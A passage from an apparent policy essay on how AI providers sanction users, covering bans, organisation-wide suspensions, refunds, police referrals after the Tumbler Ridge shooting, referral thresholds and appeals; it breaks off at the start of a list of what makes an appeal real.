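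A ban is far less serious than detention, so providers can fairly disclose less than a state must. Advocates would be too expensive for most bans. Using them would make more sense when a provider accuses a company of working for a hostile government, since hundreds of employees could lose access based on evidence that none of them is allowed to see.

### Whether explanations change what users do

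Explanations might also prevent future violations. The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators and bots remove posts and sometimes explain why. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) applied regression models to a sample of 32 million posts to relate explanations to what users did next. They found that explanations reduced the odds of future removals, and that explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those from bots.

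In a MetaFilter thread also titled *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a Reddit moderator said that explaining every removal would reduce future removals by about 20%, but that writing so many explanations would not reduce their workload. This objection matters less to an AI provider, which can automate the message. Another commenter raised the more serious problem that moderators may explain themselves mainly to people they expect to respond well. If so, the improvement attributed to the explanations would have happened anyway.

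Enforcement can also change behaviour by itself. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) compared Facebook users whose comments scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with users whose comments scored just below it. The users above the threshold later broke fewer rules. Studies of explanations therefore need to compare people who faced the same penalty, some with an explanation and some without.

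More recent work on Reddit supports the original finding. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes an analysis of about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and the effect was stronger if they received an explanation or guidelines.

Fewer removals could also mean that explanations taught people to evade detection. The same study gives some reason to doubt this, because users' later posts also received more upvotes, which evasion alone would not explain. But Reddit posts are public, so other users can report what the software misses. In a private chat with an AI model, evasion would be harder to distinguish from compliance.

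The type of explanation seems to matter too. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit and found that longer messages were associated with more "resistance", an unusually high rate of later violations. The association was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account being too new to post. Messages that used more causal reasoning went with less resistance overall, so the results favour short, specific reasons over long explanations.

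Every message in Zhou and colleagues' data was an explanation, so they did not compare explanations with silence. Moderators may also write longer explanations to the worst offenders. The study is therefore weak evidence for telling people nothing, even when the accusation is serious.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal and found that 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

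The benefits may not extend to people who read explanations addressed to others. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared Reddit users who had commented in threads containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more, but their posts were not significantly better. An AI provider might make its rules clearer by publishing anonymised examples of bans, but it should not expect these to replace individual notices.

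All these studies concern people who could keep posting. Permanently banned users have lost their accounts, so explanations can improve conduct mainly when they accompany a warning or a temporary restriction.

Platforms can also advise users before they break a rule. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 97,616 Reddit users, some of whom saw relevant rules while drafting a post. Automatic removals fell by 34.9%, but removals by human moderators did not fall significantly. An AI provider could similarly show the relevant rule when a user connects a prohibited coding tool. It should be more careful with requests about weapons, because an attacker could keep rewording a prompt until the warning disappeared, without risking a ban.

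## Choosing a proportionate sanction

A provider that is sure a user broke a rule still has to decide how much access to take away. A developer who connects a prohibited coding tool and a gang that writes phishing emails have both broken the rules, but few people would want both permanently banned. The table lists the main sanctions from lightest to heaviest.

| Sanction | What the user loses | Whether the provider can undo it | What should come first |
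|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | One answer | Yes | Nothing, but the user should see that the provider blocked it |
| Warning | Nothing yet, but the next breach may cost more | Yes, by deleting the record | A check that a breach is likely |
| Loss of a feature | For example, help with security work | Yes | Notice and time to reply, unless waiting is dangerous |
| Temporary suspension | All access for a time | Access yes, lost working time no | The same, plus a fixed date for review |
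| Permanent ban | The account, and perhaps saved work and money | Only if the provider kept the data | Human review and a chance to respond |
| Bans on linked accounts | Every account that the provider attributes to the same person | As for a ban, but more people may suffer | Separate evidence for each link |

Warnings make the next penalty heavier. The email suspending jungwuk, the developer accused of child exploitation, mentioned an earlier warning that jungwuk could not find. Users should therefore be able to contest a warning when they receive it, and Anthropic gives them an email address for this purpose.

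A deadline can also replace an immediate penalty. OpenAI gives users in Italy 60 days to complete an age check. If they don't, it disables their account until they do. Users know what they must do to regain access.

### Matching the sanction to the breach

A sanction is proportionate if its severity fits the gravity of the breach, the strength of the evidence and the user's past conduct. Heavier sanctions need stronger evidence. Providers should judge gravity by the harm the conduct could do to people, rather than by their own annoyance.

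Past conduct is easy to misjudge. In February 2026, Google cut off users who had connected Antigravity, its AI coding app, to third-party tools such as the agent OpenClaw. In *Appeal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber described being suspended twice. They assumed OpenClaw caused the first suspension, admitted using it, and got their access back in three days. They later concluded that the real cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to reset their usage quota early. It was still running, so Google suspended them again.

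A second breach shows defiance only if the user knew what the first one was. Before punishing a second breach more heavily, a provider should check whether it identified the conduct in its first notice. If it didn't, it should treat the second breach as a first one.

### Whether a ban is a punishment

Punishment imposes a loss on someone because they deserve it, so it requires fault, while prevention requires only a risk. Providers mostly justify bans as prevention. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumers outside Europe, the company may close an account if the user broke the rules, if the law requires it, or if their use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, which does not require a breach of the rules.

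A provider that claims only to prevent harm should restrict access no more than the danger requires, and should restore it when the danger has passed. A permanent ban is hard to reconcile with this because it assumes that the person will always be dangerous. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who tried to make a nerve agent, but it makes little sense for a student who resold a subscription. A provider could let people like the student reapply after a year.

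Permanent bans plausibly also deter other users who know about the penalty and have an account they value. But hardly anybody sees another user being banned from a private chat service, so most of the deterrence must come from the published rules, and a provider could publish a one-year ban just as easily as a permanent one.

### The case for banning without warning

The best argument for immediate bans in grave cases is that warnings help offenders. Someone who asks for sexual images of children already knows that this is forbidden, and would learn from a warning only that the provider has noticed. A gang that steals $2,000 a day would take another $60,000 if it were given 30 days to stop. It could also use the time to copy its work and move to new accounts.

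These reasons justify suspending the account before a hearing, as in the earlier pathogen example, but they do not justify skipping the hearing. The provider can turn the suspension into a ban once someone has considered the user's reply or the deadline for replying has passed.

Providers can also claim urgency too readily. VentureBeat quoted Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity at Google, as saying that Google had to shut off "malicious usage" quickly in February because it had badly degraded the service for other users. He admitted that some of the people affected had not known about the rule. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), on 27 February Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools and added the names of three prohibited tools to its FAQ.

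Overloaded servers are an emergency for a provider, but it might have been enough for Google to slow down the heaviest users. Some of them could have got around a limit by spreading requests over several accounts, so Google may have needed to take stronger action against them. For everybody else, an email naming the prohibited tools would probably have solved most of the problem, but Google published a list of those tools only after the bans.

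### Linked accounts and whole organisations

A ban prevents little if the same person has another account, so providers look for shared cards, devices and internet addresses. But families, offices and universities share these too. Suppose a provider is 90% sure that the holder of one account is a fraudster and 80% sure that the same person holds a second. If the two judgments are independent, it can be only 72% sure that the second account belongs to a fraudster. That may not be enough for a permanent ban, even if the case against the first account is strong. For a third account, linked to the second with the same 80% confidence, the figure falls to 58%.

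The problem is more serious when a provider suspends a whole organisation. On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, with a notice that did not name the rule it had supposedly broken. More than 60 people lost access to Claude and to the integrations and conversation histories they used for work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that they regained access after 15 hours. According to NDTV, Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, wrote that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive. It is unclear whether Anthropic found the mistake itself or reacted to the publicity.

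One Monday, everyone at an agricultural technology company received emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their accounts, according to an employee's post on the forum Hacker News (alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*). Reports of the case's size conflict because the employee first said it involved about 70 users, then corrected the number to 110, explaining that the old one was out of date.

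Each email looked like a personal ban and linked to a personal appeal form. The employee first suspected phishing, then tried to remember what they had done wrong, and learned only from colleagues that everybody had received the same message. Anthropic had not warned the firm's administrators. A day and a half later, the firm had no reply and was wondering whether conversations about fertiliser were to blame.

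The firm's separate API account kept working. If the company was too dangerous to have access to Claude, Anthropic should have closed that account too. If one employee was the problem, it should have suspended only that employee. Anthropic may have had evidence about the staff accounts that did not apply to the API, but nothing it told the firm suggests this.

Collective suspensions also multiply the effect of false positives. Suppose each of 110 employees has an independent 0.1% chance per year of a wrongful flag. If the provider suspends only the person flagged, each employee has a 0.1% chance of wrongly losing access. If it suspends everyone, each has a chance of about 10%:

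*1 − 0.999¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.104*

A resentful employee could even shut down their employer's access on purpose by typing a few forbidden requests.

#### When one person's conduct justifies suspending everyone

A provider can reasonably cut off a whole organisation in a few situations:

- The organisation itself is behind the misuse, as with a company set up to run scams.
- Its members share a login or key, so the provider can't separate the offender from the rest.
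- An attacker controls the administrator's account.
- The provider asked the organisation to remove the offender, and it refused or did nothing.

Otherwise, the provider should suspend the individual. A dishonest firm could then give the offender a new account, but doing so after a clear request would be evidence against the firm.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with business customers comes close to this approach. If one user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that user, and may suspend the user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. Before suspending the whole customer, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, unless it needs to act without notice. This protection is limited because the customer is responsible for everything its users do. OpenAI could therefore treat one user's breach as the customer's own and suspend the whole customer without first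 asking it to suspend that user.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may suspend a customer's entire access if it reasonably believes that "any User" is breaking the rules. To terminate the contract for a breach, Anthropic must describe the breach and allow 30 days to fix it. It makes sense to require less procedure for suspension, which is supposed to be the milder measure, but the terms don't limit how long a suspension can last. Anthropic could therefore lock a firm out for six months without ever describing the breach or allowing 30 days to fix it.

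A time limit would close this gap. After a week, say, the provider would have to restore access, restrict only the accounts it still suspects, or start the formal termination process.

#### What to tell the administrator

Each business customer should name an administrator for the provider to contact before suspending everyone at the company, or at the same time if waiting would be unsafe. Besides the details that belong in any notice, the provider should tell the administrator which account is concerned, what they must do and by when, and how to reach a person who can lift the suspension. An administrator at the agricultural company could then have explained in one email why its staff ask about fertiliser.

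When a provider tells an employer why it suspended a member of staff, it may reveal that the person is suspected of a crime. An innocent person falsely accused of child exploitation could lose their job, which is far worse than losing access to a chatbot. For accusations like this, the provider should suspend the employee's access, tell the administrator only that it did so for a suspected breach, and send the details to the employee. If the administrator is the suspect, the provider should write to someone else, such as the person who signed the contract.

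### When a sanction spreads to other services

A user banned from Claude loses access to Claude, but a Google suspension can do much more damage because Google also runs people's email, photos and payments. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how fear of such a suspension spread among developers over the last weekend of November.

On 28 November, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said Antigravity had required an identity check and he was banned while trying to complete it. Many developers concluded that they could lose their Gmail by using Google's AI. Noah had his account back within a day. On 30 November, Google said the suspension was "a mistake on our part" and had nothing to do with AI usage. Its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had produced a false positive. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake,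 not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirming this.

The denial covers less than it seems to. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports Noah's own explanation, which was that he had activated a trial on a long-inactive account and that this combination had set off the fraud detection. So he had not broken any rule about AI, but signing up for an AI product may still have helped trigger the suspension.

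Google said it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity first, then disables only the service they misused. *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google wrote this limit into Antigravity's terms by 1 December. Users who violate the terms can now lose access to Antigravity, and can appeal, but the violation will have "no impact on your broader Google account". Under the old terms, users risked only their Antigravity and Gemini CLI accounts, so the change does more to make the limit explicit than to lighten the penalty. It would not have helped Noah, because Google did not suspend him for breaking Antigravity's terms.

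Some developers responded by recommending a separate Google account for trying Gemini. This could backfire, because a spare account kept as a precaution can look a lot like one of several used for fraud. Noah's account was a secondary one, and according to Faisal, Google's notice said it seemed to have been created or used alongside multiple other accounts to break the rules.

A provider should generally restrict only the service where the danger is. Letting someone who misused a coding tool keep using their email doesn't make them more dangerous. If an account is hijacked, however, the provider may need to lock every service for a few hours, because the thief can read the owner's messages and reset their other passwords. This lock protects the owner, so the owner should be able to end it by proving who they are. Google began expanding text-message verification for this purpose on 1 December.

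A payments suspension can spread to a company's other services. The developer Ed Andersen wrote that Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. A company that suspects fraud could hold the money without removing the customer from other programmes. It would then only have to restore the payments account once the suspicion was cleared up.

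### Saved work, refunds and hidden restrictions

Some of the harm from a ban has nothing to do with preventing misuse, and a provider can remove it cheaply.

#### Saved work

The right to export data after a ban is of little use if the data is already gone. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to delete a user's data after ending their access. In the forum thread *ChatGPT falsely deactivating account and then charging customer*, an OpenAI user reported that their chats had disappeared within about two weeks and that they had been unable to export them.

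Early deletion can also make an appeal harder to win. When OpenAI ends a business contract, it normally deletes the customer's content within 30 days, but it may keep content that it considers abusive. It could therefore keep the messages that seem to show abuse and delete the surrounding conversations that explain them. Providers should keep the whole account until any appeal is over and let the user download it. They can leave dangerous content, such as working malware, out of the download.

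#### Refunds and continued billing

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, subscribers who lose access for a violation get no refund. If Anthropic ends a subscription for another reason, it refunds the unused part, provided the subscription was bought on its website. On a $200 monthly plan that ends after five days, that refund would be about $167. Keeping the money is in effect a fine, since it doesn't make anybody safer. It also gives the provider a small financial reason to attribute a closure to a violation.

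Consumer payments to OpenAI are non-refundable except where the law requires a refund. A banned user with a legal right to a refund may struggle to claim it, because OpenAI tells people to log in with the account it charged. A provider should automatically return the unused part of a subscription, minus any losses it can prove the user caused. If the card was stolen, the money should go to the card's owner.

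Billing sometimes continues after access has ended. The agricultural company received a renewal bill for its API account after Anthropic had banned its administrators' email addresses, so they could not see what they were paying for. Users in the OpenAI thread also described being charged after their accounts closed. A provider can prevent this by automatically pausing payments when it suspends an account.

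#### Restrictions that users don't know about

ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, quotes a passage from Anthropic's Usage Policy that allows the company to slow a user's access and "block or modify model outputs". The site suggests that modifying outputs without telling users could be a deceptive practice under US consumer law.

Secretly worsening an answer is usually harder to justify than refusing to give one, whether or not it is illegal. After a refusal, the user can look elsewhere, but they may rely on an answer if they don't know it was deliberately weakened. An innocent programmer could put faulty code into a product. They would also keep paying full price and could not appeal a sanction they didn't know about.

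Some hidden restrictions are probably accidents of bad design. In *Request for Account Review*, another post on Google's forum, a user described a "silent ban" in April 2026. Gemini CLI and Antigravity stopped working and returned error codes, and the user concluded from their own research that a third-party tool was the likely cause. If the error message had named the rule, the user would not have needed to do that research.

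Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for most of Europe allow the company to take down material that belongs to a third party. The company then makes reasonable efforts to tell whoever posted or owns the material why, unless doing so would break the law, compromise an investigation or cause harm. This rule is reasonable, and Anthropic could also apply it to slowed access and modified answers, telling the user about them once any reason for secrecy has ended.

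## Reporting users to the police

Unlike a ban, a police referral (a report that a provider makes to law enforcement on its own initiative) can't be reversed. Once officers have the user's name and messages, they can question the user, search their home or arrest them. OpenAI restored the account of log4j, the researcher who had examined their own television, after 11 days. If it had also reported log4j as a hacker, a successful appeal would not have ended any police investigation.

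The user may also never find out that they were reported. People notice a ban when they next try to log in, but they may learn of a referral only when the police contact them. If the police do nothing, the report may stay in their files without the user having a chance to correct it.

### Compulsory reports, official requests and voluntary referrals

Users' information reaches the police in three main ways, and the protection differs for each.

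| | Who starts it | Outside check before disclosure | Whether the user hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of child sexual abuse material | The provider, because the law requires it | None | US law does not require notice |
| Answer to an official request | The police or another agency | Usually a court order or warrant | Normally, before or after disclosure |
| Referral for feared violence | The provider, by choice | None | OpenAI's promise of notice covers only official requests |

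US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know about it, though it does not require them to search for it. The center makes the reports available to the police. Providers can still be wrong about what an image shows. OpenAI made 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026. If one report in 1,000 concerned an innocent person, about 127 of those reports would be mistaken.

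OpenAI also reports requests for such material, so it may have reported the developer jungwuk, whom it banned under its child exploitation rule. Nothing in jungwuk's account of the case suggests that OpenAI told them whether it had.

Users have more protection when the authorities request their data than when a provider reports them on its own initiative. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of a user's chats (OpenAI, 2026). It normally notifies the user before disclosing the data or, if the law bans notice, after the ban expires. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for content. OpenAI can skip the legal process in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the same period.

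When OpenAI voluntarily refers a user to the police, no judge has to approve the disclosure, so the police can receive a chat that they would have needed a warrant to demand. The US Constitution's limits on searches, like its guarantee of due process, generally do not bind private companies. A federal statute restricts what communications providers may disclose voluntarily, with an exception for emergencies, but it is not settled how far it covers chats with an AI model.

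### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. Human reviewers at the company checked whether the account had broken its rules and whether to refer it to the police. It banned the user but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

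On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also wounded 27 people. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her use of ChatGPT only after the attack, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which it also gave to the police.

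O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. By then OpenAI knew what the user had gone on to do. O'Leary did not say how many harmless users OpenAI would also report to the police under the looser criteria.

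O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the attack. If it did, rechecking recent bans for violence might have led it to report this user in time. A provider that changes its criteria should apply the new ones to recent cases that narrowly failed the old ones.

What OpenAI means by "imminent" is also unclear. In April 2026 it still described its threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so if that threshold now covers the June 2025 account, OpenAI must be using the word more loosely than most users would expect.

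In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Newsday reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

#### What the lawsuits allege

The mother of a badly injured 12-year-old first sued in British Columbia, as CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* describes. In April, families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, and people who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported both sides' accounts of the decision:

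| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did reviewers find? | A "credible threat of gun violence against real people" | No credible and imminent planning that met the threshold |
| Who decided not to refer? | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved, and investigators do not report to him |
| Why? | To protect the company's image | Political and public relations factors played no part |

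The plaintiffs also allege that the investigators recommended telling the RCMP and that their superiors overruled them. In the statement that Bond quotes, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies Lehane's involvement but does not address whether anyone made that recommendation. If reviewers judged the danger correctly and someone overruled them, OpenAI would need to change who decides whether to report a user, because looser criteria would not fix the problem.

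On 21 September, the province of British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI and Altman. The consultant Parminder Kumar Sharma counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the San Francisco federal court in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs such as policing, health care and replacing the school, but has not named a sum. The suit's eight claims include failing to warn the police, aiding and abetting the shooting, and supplying ChatGPT again to someone OpenAI had banned for violent misuse. No court has tested any of these claims. OpenAI has not yet responded to their merits and says the cases should be heard in British Columbia.

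The claim about warning the police relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied this duty to an AI company.

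OpenAI can argue that a therapist examines a patient in person, whereas a provider usually has only text. It can also cite *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI has taken on part of the responsibility because it investigates threats and has a procedure for reporting them.

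Plaintiffs may also have to show that a report would have prevented the attack. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* did alert the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go.

### How many users OpenAI refers

OpenAI disclosed in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post of 30 October 2026, that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI also did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) added that the post did not give the number of banned accounts. The share of bans for violence that lead to a referral would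 be a simple indication of how high the threshold for referral is.

OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' chats in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. Unless requests rose sharply over the summer, OpenAI now reports feared violence on its own initiative more often than governments request the content of chats.

OpenAI linked to news of a farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. Investigators accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

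The referral may have saved a child's life, but the farmer denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or responding to encouragement. Police arrested him in June, so his case can't be among the 200 or more referrals from the third quarter.

OpenAI is also adding measures that stop short of reporting users to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent can often judge better than a stranger whether a threat is serious, although telling a parent could be dangerous if the teenager is writing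 about abuse at home.

### The father whom Google reported

The best-known mistaken report involved Google and predates ChatGPT. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described the case of Mark, a San Francisco father whose young son had a swollen penis in February 2021. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers. A doctor prescribed antibiotics.

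Two days later, Google disabled Mark's account. Its software had flagged the photographs as possible child abuse, and the company reported him. He explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs, and also his phone number, because Google was his mobile operator.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore his account.

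The photographs were new, so hash matching could not have found them. A classifier had to identify what they showed, and people at Google then had to judge the context without hearing from the father or the doctor. The police could find out the truth, but only by searching much of the father's private life.

A 2024 US statute has since extended the duty to report to cover child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and made providers keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days. Longer storage helps prosecutors, but it could also preserve evidence that clears someone. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse material. If many companies adopt the same detector, an innocent parent could face the same false accusation from several of them.

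### What happens when the threshold falls

Tumbler Ridge suggests that providers should report more users, but Mark's case shows the harm a mistaken report can do. Because real attackers are rare, even a careful provider will report many people who would never have hurt anyone. Each time a provider lowers its threshold for reporting, it also tends to find fewer additional attackers for each additional harmless person it reports.

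Suppose a provider's reviewers examine 10,000 alarming accounts a year, and 20 of the account holders would go on to attack someone.

| Threshold | Referrals | Future attackers referred | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 8 | 92 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 14 | 986 |
| Low | 5,000 | 18 | 4,982 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium leads to police referrals for six more attackers and 894 more people who would not have attacked, or 149 such people for each additional attacker. Lowering it from medium to low adds 999 for each additional attacker. If the police stopped a third of the attackers reported to them, those figures would rise to 447 and 2,997 for each attack prevented. Some of these people may have made criminal threats or may need help, so not every such referral is a mistake.

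Whether either reduction is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. If preventing an attack is worth $10 million, the first reduction is justified as long as referring a person who would not have attacked does them less than about $22,000 of harm on average. For the second, the limit is about $3,300. A calm visit from an officer trained in mental health might do far less harm than that, while an armed raid or 54 days in custody could do much more. A provider therefore can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how the police will respond to its reports.

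Too many referrals can even cause the police to miss attackers. Suppose the police can properly investigate 500 cases a year and choose them at random because they can't tell which matter most. At the high threshold they would investigate all eight attackers, at the medium threshold about seven of the 14, and at the low threshold about two of the 18. Providers can reduce this problem if they rank their referrals by urgency, but only if they can tell which are urgent.

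Better evidence improves the results at every threshold, and people who know the user can sometimes supply it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. The authorities later charged the user with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Her claims are unproven, but a warning from a possible victim should normally count for more than another reading of the same chat.

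### Arguments for a low and a high threshold

A low threshold for referral makes sense if a referral starts an inquiry rather than serving as a verdict. The police may know things that the chat doesn't show, such as that the user owns guns or has threatened a neighbour. A provider that waits for proof may be waiting for facts that only the police can obtain. If it bans a dangerous user without telling anyone, the user is still free to act and the provider can no longer monitor them.

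Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes high-risk cases in which ChatGPT had fuelled users' delusions and accelerated their violent planning, but early intervention averted the danger. Because these cases involve only high-risk users, they do not show how many harmless people a lower reporting threshold would affect.

Supporters of a high threshold can reply that people use chatbots to write crime novels, vent about an ex-partner or describe violent thoughts that frighten them. If people expect the police to read these chats, some will stop asking for help, and the provider will lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to a doctor. A police visit can also go badly wrong, especially when officers expect an armed attacker and find a person in a mental health crisis.

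If a stranger's message can appear under another person's login, as jungwuk believes happened to them, someone could also get an enemy falsely reported to the police by typing threats into the enemy's account. A provider should check for signs of a hijacked or shared account before it gives the police a name.

Providers' incentives have probably changed since Tumbler Ridge. Failing to report an attacker can now lead to dozens of lawsuits, while a harmless person who is reported may never discover who did it. If providers were liable only for failing to report, they would therefore have an incentive to report too much. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case showed the risks of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would make practice more consistent, but without a precise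 threshold, companies would protect themselves by reporting every violent remark.

The case for a low threshold for police referral is strongest when the evidence points to serious violence against real people, even if the date and target are unknown. Specific facts, such as a weapon the user has obtained or a place they have visited, should be enough without proof that an attack is likely, but anger or a dark story alone should not.

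### Safeguards before and after a referral

The B.C. government (2026) has asked for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for AI companies. A provider can explain whether a threat must be imminent to be reported, whether it must have an identifiable target and what counts as credible. It need not publish every warning sign, because doing so could help an attacker avoid detection. It should also give its reviewers more detailed written criteria, so that two reviewers would normally reach the same decision on the same case.

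OpenAI already investigates serious cases in more depth, using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. These experts should be able to send their advice directly to the person who decides whether to report the user to the police. That person should not be responsible for the company's publicity or sales.

Whoever decides whether to report a user should record the evidence, the experts' recommendation, the decision and the reasons, even when the decision is not to report. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, such a record could show whether the investigators recommended a referral and, if so, who rejected it. Writing the record should not delay an emergency call, since the reviewer can finish it afterwards.

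The provider should normally send the police the complete conversation that caused concern, including the model's replies, and leave them to seek a warrant for the rest of the user's history. Sending the whole history would expose years of unrelated conversations, but sending only the most alarming lines could mislead the police, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer alleges. The provider should also state what it doesn't know, such as whether the account holder wrote the messages.

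A provider that reports a user to the police can delay telling the user. US law requires the authorities to notify the target of a wiretap within 90 days of its end, although a judge can postpone this. A provider could adopt a similar deadline after a referral and extend it if the police explained why notice would still be dangerous. OpenAI already gives delayed notice after some official requests, so it would be extending an existing practice.

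If the provider later finds that it was wrong, it should promptly tell everyone who received the referral. The police should also tell the provider when they clear someone, and the provider should then reconsider any ban based on the same suspicion. Mark had to tell Google himself what the police had concluded, and Google still did not restore his account.

A provider could help show whether its threshold for referrals is sensible by publishing how many led to contact with the user, an arrest, a conviction or no action. These outcomes are imperfect evidence, because the police may lack time to act on a sound referral or may arrest someone on a mistaken one. But if the police considered nine referrals in ten baseless, the threshold would probably be too low.

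Outsiders are already struggling to get information about the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* that British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies, its practices and the attacker's interactions with its products. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order.

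OpenAI may have sound legal objections, and the chats could contain other people's private information. But the company had committed in O'Leary's letter to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The commissioner's investigation focuses on how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so even full compliance might not reveal why OpenAI decided against calling the police.

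## Appeals to the provider and the laws that require them

A provider can usually reverse a ban, though it can't take back a police referral. In an *appeal*, a user asks the provider to decide the case again. Support requests are for other problems, such as a bill or a lost password. OpenAI's forum notice *Billing and account appeal help* directs users with billing problems to a support address and banned users to a separate appeal link or form.

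This separation can leave a user stuck, as rvarella described in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the same forum. OpenAI banned rvarella on 5 June 2026, the day a software fault wrongly suspended other users. Support told them to appeal, and they received what they called an automated rejection. A support agent then suggested a second appeal, but rvarella said the system would not accept one. The agent later said that the "appropriate team" had reviewed the account, then declined to explain the decision and closed the thread. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for the ban, unrelated to the fault, but rvarella said they didn't understand the accusation, so they could not answer it.

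Running the same classifier again on the same messages isn't an appeal, because it will normally produce much the same score and repeat any mistake.

### What makes an appeal real

A user who appeals needs six things:

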